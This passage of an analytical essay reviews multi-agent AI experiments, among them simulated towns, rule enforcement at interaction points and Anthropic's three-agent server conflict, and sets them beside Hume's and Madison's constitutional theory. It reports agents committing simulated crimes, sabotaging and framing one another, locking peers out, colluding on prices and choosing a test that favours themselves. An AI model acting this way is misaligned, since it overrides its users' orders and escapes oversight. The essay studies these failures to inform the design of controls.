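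The change in the Grok agents was much larger, and Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraint of the agents around them. They may be right, but the comparison also changed which characters Grok played. Grok played all ten in its own town and only three in the mixed one, not including Anchor or Flora, so some of the drop could come from the roles.

Anchor's record suggests that neither an agent's model nor its role alone determines its conduct. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, where every agent ran on Grok, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini, as Flora and Mira did, and committed three violations. A designer who knew each agent's model and role would still have had trouble predicting which agent would be dangerous.

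The mixed town's voters did little to restrain Flora and Mira. At the start, the other eight agents had more than enough votes to expel either one. Emergence AI reports that Mira was eventually voted out, but cast the deciding vote. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese news account, places this episode in the mixed town, after an alliance between two Gemini agents had broken down. If Mira's vote was decisive, the others had not reached 70% without it, so the town removed one of its two worst offenders only with Mira's consent.

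Crime in the mixed town levelled off in the second week. The deaths of seven of the ten agents would explain this more simply than the internal restraint that Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have developed.

The survivors had trouble using their powers too. They passed a proposal to create a new agent, Lux, and the town hall marked it as implemented. They wrote a welcome protocol and a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. A 70% vote did not guarantee that a proposal would be carried out, because that still depended on the Administrator.

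### What the comparison shows about temperament

Under these rules, the number of surviving agents ranged from zero to ten, depending on which model ran them. If we measure value by the number of survivors and treat each model as a temperament, the worst-case value is 0 and the dependence on temperament is 10, the largest possible. The constitution did not prevent the worst outcomes, and the good outcomes depended on agents choosing not to commit crimes.

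The comparison is less direct than the one between Faulkner and colleagues' permanent leaders, because Akkil and colleagues changed all ten agents at once. It shows that the effect of the rules depends on the population's character, but it does not show how much damage one bad agent could do among nine good ones. Some of the differences were also not a matter of temperament. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they died because they did not do what they needed to do to survive, which is closer to incompetence than to selfishness or malice.

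The published figures also come from a single representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each setup several times and the general pattern held, but they don't report the other runs. Readers therefore can't tell how often a Grok town collapses, or whether three survivors was typical for the mixed town.

Later evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it three times with a newer Grok model and no enforcement, crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from two to seven. Someone who saw only the run without crimes might have concluded that Grok agents were peaceful. The gap between 0 and 683 crimes is probably too wide to be due to chance, especially if the pattern held in the unpublished runs, but smaller differences between the towns may be.

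### No published run with a malicious agent

Akkil and colleagues say the platform can simulate a single malicious agent, as well as agents that impersonate or manipulate others, but neither their paper nor Emergence AI's report describes such a run. The second-season plan in Emergence AI's *Emergence World* repository lists newer models but no agent instructed to do harm.

Flora's fires are the closest thing to evidence of malice, but they don't establish it. The instructions rewarded dominance and told Flora to destabilise rivals, so Flora could have set the fires to pursue its assigned goals. A proper test would keep nine agents the same, make the tenth benevolent, selfish and malicious in turn, and give it more money or votes than the rest. Nobody has published such a test on this platform.

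### Adding enforcement to the town

In *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026), Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied what happens when somebody enforces the rules. They built a smaller version of the town, CoordX World, from the published instructions and records because Emergence AI had not released the program that runs the original. CoordX World had 39 tools instead of more than 120, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. All 79 main runs used Grok because it had produced the most violent collapse in the original.

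Their controls apply at what they call the interaction point, where one agent's action takes effect on another. Most existing controls are either trained into the model or placed around a single agent through instructions and monitors. The agent's owner or developer is in charge of both kinds, so they offer other people little protection if that party is careless or hostile. In CoordX World, each action is a digitally signed entry in a record, and the action happens only if the entry is valid under a fixed set of rules, called a type.

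Their first study compared four approaches, with three runs for each setting:

| Setting | Crimes per run (average) | Refused attempts per run | Survivors (average of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Signed record only | 8.7 | 0 | 4.0 |
| All crimes refused | 0 | 29.0 | 5.0 |
| Crime quota at the lowest level | 1.3 | 12.0 | 5.0 |

Signing every action without checking it made no clear difference. A record restrains no one unless somebody uses it to refuse or punish an action.

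The quota setting placed a hard limit on the number of crimes of each type, based on how often Australians are victims of that crime, and blocked every attempt beyond it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried quotas 10, 30 and 100 times as large. No run exceeded its quota. In one run, however, agents used up their quota for intimidation and switched to punching, so limiting one harmful act can push agents towards another that is still allowed.

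The later studies, which compared refusal with punishment, also found that relying on reports exposes the agents who make them to further crimes. In the second study, offenders went on to commit 28 crimes against agents who had reported them when witnesses supplied the proof, and 33 when the signed record did. Refusing the crime in the first place does not expose anyone in this way.

### What happened to legitimate activity

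Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lost under the controls. The strictest setting removed only four of the 39 tools, all for committing crimes, so the direct loss was probably small. But that is partly because the simulation has no legitimate use for violence or arson, so justified exceptions never came up.

The available results offer only indirect evidence. In the second study, the strict setting was the only one in which every run was "stable". A run counted as stable if at least half the agents survived, they were still voting on the last day, and crime stayed within the permitted level. This shows that the town could function without the four tools, but not that honest activity improved, because the other settings could fail the test through crime alone.

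Blocking crime did not solve the town's other problems either. In one of the three strict runs in the first study, all but three agents died because they ran out of energy. Agents also wasted turns trying forbidden commands, with 75 refused attempts in one run.

### Could a majority vote the controls away?

In the study with three organisations, CoordX World's shared checks held against a host that tried to cheat. The host did not try to change the rules lawfully, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test what would happen if a vote could rewrite the type.

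In the original town, a successful vote can change important settings of the simulation. If the type were one of those settings, the hard limit would be no stronger than the 70% rule against an owner of seven agents out of ten. That owner could remove the ban on theft and arson, and the software would then enforce the new rules as strictly as the old ones. The owner could also expel the other three agents, or create more of its own so that it could lose a few votes later and still win.

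Voters in Emergence World can also approve tools that agents have written, so a type that refuses four named commands would not stop a fifth that did the same damage under another name. A separate language model reviews the code of new tools for bugs, security flaws and compliance with the platform's conventions, but not for whether the tool amounts to theft. A type that permitted only listed actions would close this gap, as long as those voters could not extend the list.

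The 70% rule does protect against a smaller faction, but it can also prevent a majority from expelling a cheating host's agents. The host's organisation had four of the ten agents, and the other two organisations had three each. No agent proposed expelling any of the host's agents, even though the host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed. If CoordX World kept the original threshold, such a proposal would have needed seven votes, and the two honest organisations had only six. They would have needed a vote from one of the host's own agents. They might have got one, since those agents had filed 15 of the complaints, but they could not have counted on it.

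Raising the threshold would make it harder for a malicious owner to change the rules, but easier for that owner to block a correction. Lowering it would do the reverse. The more promising option is to remove the most important limits from the agents' vote, as CoordX World's shared checks already did in a similar way for individual actions. If a change to the type also needed every organisation's consent, one owner could not remove the ban on theft however many agents it controlled. But each organisation could then veto any repair to the rules, including one meant to restrain that organisation. This arrangement therefore makes sense only for a short list of limits that the designers are confident they got right at the start.

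## AI agents with conflicting orders on one server

The agents in Emergence World could vote on disputes, but those in an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had no procedure for settling them. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave copies of one model conflicting orders and the power to shut one another out.

### Three orders for one program

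In each four-hour episode, the researchers ran three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's server-side code, written in Python. One copy had orders to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

All three agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could replace the others' work or remove their access. Their orders were incompatible, and no rule gave any of them priority. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

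- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all three agreed on a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the agents reached none of these outcomes within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With this many episodes, luck can't explain the difference between Mythos 5 and the older models.

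With every model, though, the agents fought before they settled. Each quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with increasing aggression while protecting their own, and some disguised their interference or framed another agent for it.

Nobody had told the agents to harm one another, and selfishness without malice could explain what they did. The server had no penalties, so a purely selfish agent had a reason to sabotage the others whenever that helped it finish its own task.

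The researchers deliberately created the conflict and assigned the administrator rights themselves. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, therefore likens the experiment to a stress test. The experiment shows how such a conflict unfolds but not how often one would arise in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the design.

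### Why equal rights did not keep the agents equal

The three agents started with the same abilities and the same rights, which included the power to take away everyone else's rights. Whichever agent locked the others out first became the most powerful actor. In SovSim, by contrast, the experimenter had decided in advance which agent would be king.

Fear of being locked out gives even a fairly considerate agent a reason to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values locking the others out at 100, because it can then finish its task, but subtracts 50 for the harm to them. It values a peaceful settlement at 60 and being locked out at 0. If it trusts the others, it waits, since 60 is more than 50. If it thinks each of the other two has an independent 10% chance of striking first, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 × 60 = 48.6, so it strikes. The other agents can reason the same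 way about it. GPT-5's peasants in SovSim had a similar problem when they emptied the pool because they expected the king to.

Agents also had motives besides fear. In one episode, Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access but noted that this would be very aggressive and might hurt real colleagues. It weighed this against an "infinite deploy war" that would leave the system unusable. Without a procedure for settling the dispute, locking the others out could seem like the responsible choice.

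The obvious remedy is to remove the agents' power to exclude one another. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company Token, argues in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that agents should never be able to disable another identity or expand their own permissions. If software enforced this rule, no agent could gain an advantage by locking the others out first. The rule would not end the dispute, because the agents could still replace one another's versions of the program.

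The commentary also proposes that when agents repeatedly overwrite one another's work, the system should stop them and return the decision to humans. A malicious agent could abuse this rule by overwriting the others' work just to keep everything at a standstill. But if the system also restored the last working version, the original Python program would keep running and the agent could cause only delay. That is a much better worst case than handing the server to whichever agent was fastest.

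Whoever enforces these rules could still exempt its own agents, as the dishonest host did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study.

### Victories that the winner gave back

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counted these episodes as truces. It also reports that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. It concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and may resort to force sooner.

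Once an agent had locked the others out, no rule required it to let them back in, so the outcome depended on its restraint. A less restrained agent could have kept control and finished its own migration, and a malicious one could have destroyed the program. The rules therefore had a very poor worst-case value, even though Mythos 5 agents usually reached a truce.

Anthropic did not test a malicious agent. Each episode used three copies of one model, so changing the model changed all three agents' dispositions at once, as it did in Emergence World's single-model towns. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes, which may have made agreement easier. Two Mythos 5 agents might have had more trouble reaching a truce with an Opus 4.6 agent that kept escalating. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory will not all be Claude models.

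### Tournaments and the users who lost

Many of the truces went as an observer would hope. The agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly while its peers had acted with integrity.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by agreeing to hold a tournament. They compared the program's performance in each language, and the best version won. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up control of the program, which meant abandoning their users' orders.

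The commentary's objection is that the truce succeeded while the users' instructions failed. Judged by how many orders the agents carried out, a tournament is no better than a lockout:

| How the conflict ended | Orders carried out | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Force | At most one | The agent that locked the others out |
| Passivity | At most one | The agent that kept going |
| Truce by tournament | One | The agents, using a test that one of them proposed |
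| Truce with a request for human help | None yet | The humans |
| Not settled | None securely | Nobody |

A tournament still avoids further sabotage, leaves a working program, and produces a result the agents can check. If the users' priority was performance, it may have picked the right language. But the agents couldn't know the users' priority without asking, and the losing agents conceded a choice that belonged to their users.

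Agreement among agents can also harm people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. This cooperation benefited every seller, but any customers would have paid higher prices.

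That makes it hard to say how accommodating an agent should be. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want agents to pursue their assigned goal rather than a group's, but not so eagerly that they take extreme action. The agents in this experiment fought too hard for their users' orders at the start, and in the tournaments two of them dropped those orders too easily. Asking a human avoids both failures, provided someone answers.

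### Who should choose the test

The Rust agent's written reasoning shows why it proposed an objective, verifiable criterion. It expected Rust to win such a contest and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept but would probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing a measure for the result it will give.

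A test can be objective and still favour the party that proposed it. Take these invented results for three finished versions of a program:

| Measure | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 90,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Seconds needed to build the program | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Hours the owner's staff need to learn the code | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Rust wins on speed, Go on build time and TypeScript on ease of learning. Whoever picks the measure can therefore pick the winner without cheating, even if anyone can verify all nine figures.

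Requiring everyone's consent to the measure gives some protection, but the losers in Anthropic's example did consent. Consent does little if the proposer can predict the test's result better than the other agents can, or if the others care more about ending the conflict than about winning it. Drawing lots would prevent any agent from biasing the result, but the choice would not depend on the quality of the three versions.

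A better rule is that nobody with a stake in the result should choose the test. People can sometimes meet this condition by agreeing on the rules before they know which side they will be on, but each of these agents had its language from the start. The choice therefore belonged to the users or the program's owner, and to the owner if the users disagreed. The commentary similarly argues that the final judgment on whether the work meets the user's needs should be made outside the agents' negotiation.

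Even a fair test would not have forced a malicious agent to accept the result. The losers still had administrator rights after the tournament and could have used them to take the program back. They kept their word, but nothing on the server forced them to. To protect the result from a malicious loser, the owner would have had to remove the losing agents' access or never give all three agents full control.

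### Leaders with and without real authority

Another way to avoid such conflicts is to put one agent in charge. Anthropic tried a version of this in a different experiment, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In some groups, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and instructed the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad under every arrangement. According to the commentary, naming a chief executive failed because that agent had no power to cancel work or control the budget. None of the agents fighting over the server had a title, but each could take control of the machine.

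An agent can also end up in charge because it has more resources, without any human appointing it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agent that had started the unsanctioned group handed its work to a successor with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others.

Central control seems to help when the agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks with simulated users who shared resources, such as the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some separate agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated team leader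 and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget.

These are average results, though, and the case for a single agent looks weaker in the worst case. A single agent that serves everybody avoids conflict between agents, but if it is malicious, or if its owner favours one user, every user still depends on it and no other agent is there to stop it. A team leader with real control over the budget poses the same risk on a smaller scale.

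Paliskara and colleagues also found a useful rule that puts nobody in charge. They blocked agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than running the task again. This rule could have helped the three agents on Anthropic's server, which began by mistaking one another's orders for hostility, because it keeps agents from acting before they check what the others want. But a malicious agent could read every message and ignore them all.

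## Constitutions designed on the assumption that rulers are knaves

On Anthropic's server, an agent's only protection against a lockout was the restraint of the other two agents. Political writers have argued for centuries that nobody should have to rely on a ruler's restraint. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version in the early 1740s. In 1788, James Madison and Alexander Hamilton argued similarly in *The Federalist*, newspaper essays defending the proposed US Constitution. All three wrote mainly about selfish rulers, and some of their remedies fail against a malicious one.

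### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorses the maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave who cares only about private interest. Hume also admits that the maxim is "false in fact", and finds it strange that a false belief about people could be a sound basis for government. The explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. People are less honest in groups. Fear of disgrace restrains individuals, but a party applauds members who serve its interests, and they soon learn to ignore everyone else's complaints.
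2. Assemblies decide by majority. If most members follow their own interests, the assembly acts as if it had no public-spirited members.
3. Self-interest always does sway the majority.
4. Well-designed rules can make it profitable for selfish officials to serve the public.
5. Without such rules, the public depends on its rulers' good will, which Hume regards as no security at all.

A designer should therefore choose rules that would work even if every official were selfish.

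Farrant and Paganelli restate the first step in economic terms. A member who cheats damages the whole party's reputation but bears only a fraction of the damage. In a party of 50, a member whose cheating does 100 units of damage to the party's reputation bears just 2 of them.

Hume's argument depends mostly on the third step, which he asserts without arguing for it. Majority rule exaggerates whichever disposition is more common. In an assembly of 101 members who each have an independent 60% chance of being selfish, the chance of a selfish majority is about 98%. If each member's chance is 40%, the chance of a selfish majority drops to about 2%. An assembly can therefore behave much better than its average member as easily as much worse.

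None of this applies to a single ruler, who can't hide in a party or follow a majority. Hume argues instead that the same legal powers can be too great in one king's or minister's hands and too small in another's, because such people differ in ambition, ability, courage and wealth. In another of the *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume gives the example of France, which suffered oppression and rebellion under Henry III and recovered under Henry IV with the same form of government. In the terms used here, the French monarchy had a high dependence on temperament.

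Hume thinks good rules can reduce this dependence, and cites Genoa as evidence. The Genoese state was in constant disorder, while many of the same people ran the city's Bank of St George honestly and well for several generations. The comparison is useful because it holds the people fixed and changes the institution. But a bank is easier to run than a state, which may explain part of the difference.

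### Why written limits are not enough

Madison, in *The Federalist 47* (1788), defines tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, even if the people holding it were elected. The usual remedy is the separation of powers. Critics complained that the proposed Constitution violated this principle because the president could veto laws and the Senate would try impeachments. Madison replied that the principle forbids one body from holding the whole power of two branches, but allows each branch some say in what the others do. He found such mixing in all eleven state constitutions he reviewed.

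Madison wanted the branches' powers mixed because, as he argues in *The Federalist 48* (1788), a written boundary between branches, which he calls a "parchment barrier", does not stop the strongest branch from crossing it. The strongest branch at the time was usually the legislature, which controlled public money and had powers too broad to define precisely.

Virginia's constitution expressly separated the three branches of government, but the judges and the governor depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature had often decided matters that belonged to the courts and was getting used to directing the executive. The other branches could not resist effectively, because the legislature could turn any disputed decision into a binding law.

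Pennsylvania's Council of Censors examined whether officials had obeyed the state constitution. Meeting in 1783 and 1784, it found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury and altered judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. The executive had broken the rules too, though Madison attributes most of those breaches to the war or to the legislature's wishes. Two states chosen by an advocate don't prove a general law, but they show that officials can break clear rules even when the violations are officially recorded.

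A limit that software enforces is stronger than one that is only written down, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town showed when its software refused commands to commit crimes. But Madison's problem of restraining those in power still applies to whoever controls the software.

### Giving each branch the means and a motive

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposes giving each branch both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. Officeholders' ambitions should depend on the powers of their office, so that even knaves can restrain one another. For example, a judge who cares nothing for justice will still object when the legislature starts deciding cases, because the judge loses authority.

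This works only if the branches are independent. Madison therefore wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing and paying the members of the others. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 73* (1788) that "a power over a man's support is a power over his will". Under the Constitution, Congress can neither raise nor lower a president's salary during the term.

The veto gives the president a means of self-defence. A bill that the president rejects becomes law only if two-thirds of both houses pass it again. Hamilton thought the veto could also stop bad laws, even if the president never used it, because legislators who expect a veto may not try to pass them. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be safe, since a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Hamilton expected presidents to be readier to use a veto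 that Congress can override, because it succeeds only if more than a third of one house agrees with them.

In a legislature with two houses, a harmful scheme needs the support of both. Madison argues in *The Federalist 62* (1788) that this protection increases with the difference between the houses. If each house has a 10% chance of supporting a harmful scheme and the chances are independent, the chance that both do is 1%. If the same faction controls both, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one house.

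Congress can remove a president through impeachment, in which the House of Representatives accuses and the Senate convicts by a two-thirds vote. Hamilton, in *The Federalist 66* (1788), explains that this division keeps the same people from being both accuser and judge. He also concedes that if two-thirds of the Senate joined the president in a corrupt treaty, the senators would not convict themselves. The public would then have to rely on having chosen trustworthy people and on having made such a conspiracy hard to organise.

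These thresholds can also help a bad president. In today's 100-member Senate, if everyone votes, 34 loyal senators can prevent a conviction and sustain every veto, but they are far too few to pass a law.

### Which checks survive malice

Hume's knave is selfish rather than malicious. Some of Madison's checks depend on that and others don't.

| Check | Selfish president | Malicious president |
|---|---|---|
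| Every law needs both houses | Cannot legislate alone | Cannot legislate alone |
| Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto | Vetoes a bill when it pays | May veto everything, but faces an override |
| The prospect of opposition | May drop a harmful plan | May try it anyway |
| Impeachment | Fear of removal may deter | Removal ends the harm after it has begun |

The first two checks hold whatever the president wants, as long as the other branches resist. Madison's design gives them a selfish reason to resist, so it can restrain a malicious president even if every member of Congress is a knave. Its most valuable feature here is that it relies much more on the motives of the people doing the checking than on the president's.

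However, selfish checkers can be bought. Hume's example is the British House of Commons, which controlled public money and could have taken over the whole government. The king's veto was a formality and could not have stopped it. According to Hume, the Commons held back because the crown had so many offices to hand out that enough members found it profitable to support the king. He opposed private bribery but defended this patronage as necessary to the balance of the constitution. A rich and malicious ruler could use the same method to buy off the body meant to restrain it.

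A malicious ruler may pay more than a selfish one to get a harmful act past a check. In the earlier example, the act was worth 80 to a selfish actor and 110 to a malicious one, and each would pay up to that much.

The other gap is that Madison's checks protect better against harmful laws, which take time and many people to pass, than against powers one person can use without anyone else's consent. A president who already commands an army can give a ruinous order without a new law, and impeachment comes too late to undo it.

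Madison also considered protecting minorities by setting up a guardian independent of the public, such as a hereditary ruler, and called this "a precarious security". The guardian could side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. Madison preferred a large republic with so many different interests that a majority could seldom unite around an injustice. That protection requires the interests to differ, so a hundred AI agents with one owner would not provide it.

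### Why plan for rulers worse than average

Brennan and Buchanan, the economists who gave the example of the builder's contract, accept in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985) that most officials may be decent. But they argue that planning for the average official underestimates the harm, because bad officials do disproportionate damage.

In their example, half of all monopolists restrict output to maximise profit, and the other half act in the public interest and restrict nothing. When demand follows a straight line, the loss to society rises with the square of the output withheld. If each profit-maximiser withholds 10 units, it causes a loss of 10² = 100, so the average loss across all monopolists is (100 + 0)/2 = 50. A monopolist who withheld the average amount, 5 units, would cause a loss of only 25. To cause the average loss of 50, a monopolist would have to withhold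 √50, or about 7.1 units.

The right model is therefore a monopolist who is worse than the average but better than the worst. This is less pessimistic than Hume's maxim, especially when knaves are rare. If only 1% of monopolists withheld 10 units, the average loss would be 1, the same as if every monopolist withheld one unit. A designer who assumed that all monopolists were knaves would overestimate the loss a hundredfold. Treating everyone as a knave makes more sense if losses rise much more steeply than in this example, or if nobody can estimate how common knaves are. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* (Kogelmann, 2015) goes further, arguing that every existing defence of the self-interest assumption fails, including the one based on rising losses.

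Brennan and Buchanan also argue that knaves will be more common in office than in the population. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be whoever planned to exploit it most. They suggest that political power similarly goes to the people who value it most, often because they want to impose something on everyone else. Suppose ten people compete for an office, each with an independent 10% chance of being a would-be abuser, and an abuser always outbids non-abusers. The chance that an abuser wins is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

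This argument seems right where an actor can buy control, but it is weaker where voters can judge the candidates. In Faulkner and colleagues' fishing groups, competitive candidates often received no votes.

A small minority of selfish knaves can also end cooperation among people who would have preferred it. In one of Brennan and Buchanan's games, a player gains $1 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but avoids losing $20 by refusing to cooperate with an exploitative one. A mildly altruistic player, who values a dollar for the partner at ten cents, cooperates only if at least 90% of potential partners would do the same.

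Brennan and Buchanan discuss malice only briefly. They imagine a person who spends a fifth of any income on harming a neighbour, with each dollar spent doing a dollar of harm. The neighbour avoids 20 cents of harm for every dollar the malicious person loses, and so has a reason to impoverish that person even without bearing a grudge. This supports limiting a powerful actor's resources, since the limits reduce harm even if no penalty can change what the actor wants. However, people who can't identify the malicious person may start treating everyone as malicious.

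The people who write a constitution may be knaves too. Farrant and Paganelli argue that Buchanan ends up relying on angels to write and enforce the constitution that restrains everybody else. They find Hume more consistent, because the British constitution he admired emerged from centuries of conflict between knaves, without an angelic author. But Hume's example is not much help to someone who has to design an institution now.

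### Precautions that create other dangers

*Precautionary Constitutionalism* (Vermeule, 2014) treats Hume's maxim as a precaution, like a rule that keeps a new drug off the market until someone shows that it is safe. Vermeule presents the strongest case for such precautions before criticising it. The standard objection in drug regulation is that going without a drug is also risky, so a precaution may do more harm than it prevents. Constitutional precautions carry a similar risk, because a government with enough vetoes to prevent any abuse of power may be unable to respond to an invasion.

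People who want to prevent the same worst case can still disagree about which precaution to take. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, Edmund Randolph opposed a single president as "the foetus of monarchy". James Wilson replied that a single president would be the best safeguard against tyranny.

Hamilton anticipated part of the objection. A veto that can stop bad laws can also stop good ones, but he thought this did little harm because governments of the time changed their laws too often. His reply holds only if leaving things as they are is usually safe.

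A made-up example shows when the assumption that rulers are knaves matters. Suppose one body approves 90% of good measures and 30% of bad ones. If three such bodies judge independently and all must agree, 73% of good measures pass (0.9³) and 3% of bad ones (0.3³). Out of every hundred measures of each kind, the two extra vetoes block 17 more good ones and 27 more bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the extra vetoes are worth having unless losing a good measure does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as passing a bad one, which could easily happen in an emergency.

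If one of the three bodies is malicious and rejects every good measure, the share of good measures that pass falls from 73% to zero. Allowing the other two to overrule it would raise that share to 81%, but 9% of bad measures would also pass, because the third body's honest objections would no longer count. Requiring two-thirds majorities for an override is a compromise between the risk of a malicious veto and the risk of passing bad measures.

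Precautions can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Hume retells Cicero's complaint that the Roman laws against oppression by provincial governors led them to steal more. A governor who would otherwise have stolen only enough to satisfy his own greed also had to steal enough to bribe the judges and other powerful men in Rome. If he wanted to keep 100 and needed 50 for bribes, the laws raised the province's loss from 100 to 150. The laws backfired because the judges could be bribed, so how well a penalty works depends on how independent the people imposing it are.

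Letting the ruler act quickly but only for a short time can reduce the risk of paralysis. Vermeule describes a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman under which a president could keep emergency powers only with the approval of successively larger supermajorities in Congress, so an ever smaller minority could end the emergency. This would restrain a president who invents a crisis to stay powerful, but it would do little to stop one who can cause irreversible damage before the first vote. A designer would therefore still need hard limits on what emergency powers include.

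### Whether distrust makes people worse

Another objection is that rules written for knaves may turn people into knaves. Frey (1997) warns in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* that laws that express distrust can destroy citizens' and politicians' good will towards the state. Frey still wants a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, but fundamentally based on trust in people.

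Goodin (2000), in *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, tests Hume's case for designing institutions for knaves by applying it to contracts. Goodin agrees that such institutions will lead more people to keep their promises if good people stay good regardless, but then supposes that enforcement demoralises people, and asks how severe this effect must be before simple trust works better.

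A short calculation shows how such a threshold behaves. Let *v* be the share of people who keep their contracts without enforcement, and *e* the share of everyone else whom enforcement compels to do so. Let *d* be the share of the virtuous who stop being virtuous once enforcement begins. Without enforcement, a share *v* keep their contracts. With it, the share is

*v*(1 − *d*) + *e*[1 − *v*(1 − *d*)].

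Trust works better if *d* is greater than *e*(1 − *v*) / [*v*(1 − *e*)].

| Virtuous without enforcement (*v*) | Others whom enforcement compels (*e*) | Loss of virtue needed to reverse Hume's conclusion (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | No loss is large enough |

Frey's worry is therefore most serious when a mostly honest group adopts weak enforcement. If enforcement compels a larger share of the dishonest than the share of people who were initially honest, even a total loss of virtue would not reverse the result. Malicious people have no virtue to lose, but threats may not compel them either, which lowers *e*. A hard limit raises *e* to 100% for the acts it covers, but it can still do damage elsewhere, because people who have stopped caring may neglect whatever nobody enforces.

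Defenders of Hume's approach reply that firm constraints cultivate virtue better than their absence does. They argue that political activity itself turns people into knaves, so a trusting constitution would not keep politicians good. One possible reason constraints would help is that people who have to behave well get into the habit of it. If the defenders are right, *d* is negative, and enforcement both restrains knaves and cultivates virtue. The evidence on motivation doesn't clearly favour either side, since economists still dispute some of the experiments that seem to show rewards and penalties weakening people's other motives.

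There is hardly any evidence about AI agents. The closest is Abdullah X's experiment with the confidential file, where models tested the software guard but not the written rule. That looks a little like Frey's effect, but the written rule may just have made it clearer what the models should not do.

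## Two formal models of when divided power restrains a ruler

Madison expected ambitious branches to restrain one another, but he left open how large the rewards of office must be and what happens if the branches would rather collude and share what they take. Two models published in 1997 help answer these questions. One concerns branches of government that share control of a budget, and the other concerns citizens who must decide whether to defend one another against a ruler. Both assume selfish rulers, so they need some reworking before they apply to malicious ones.

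### The price of one honest ruler

Suppose a ruler controls a public budget of *y* in each period. The ruler can seize all of it once, after which voters elect someone else, or can take a smaller amount *r* every period and stay in office. If the ruler values income in the next period at a fraction *d* of income now, staying in office is worth

*r* + *dr* + *d*²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − *d*).

A selfish ruler therefore holds back only if

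*r*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *y*.

With *y* = 100 and *d* = 0.9, *r* must be at least 10. If voters concede less than 10 a period, they lose the whole 100, because the ruler does better by seizing it and leaving.

Persson's lecture notes *Political Economics II* (2020) give a version of this condition that also allows for obstacles to theft. Voters announce what they require for re-election, the ruler sets policy, and then the election takes place. If the ruler values re-election at *R* and enjoys only a share *k* of whatever they divert, voters must concede *y* − *R*/*k*, or nothing if that number is negative. With *y* = 100, *R* = 90 and *k* = 1, the concession is again 10. If courts and auditors made theft so difficult that the ruler enjoyed only half the proceeds, seizing 100 would be worth 50, which is less than the 90 from re-election, so voters would not have to concede anything.

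These are the best results voters can hope for. Persson assumes that all voters apply the same standard, which he admits is unrealistic. He also notes that a ruler who knows more than voters do about the cost of public services can take more.

### Two branches that can each reach the money

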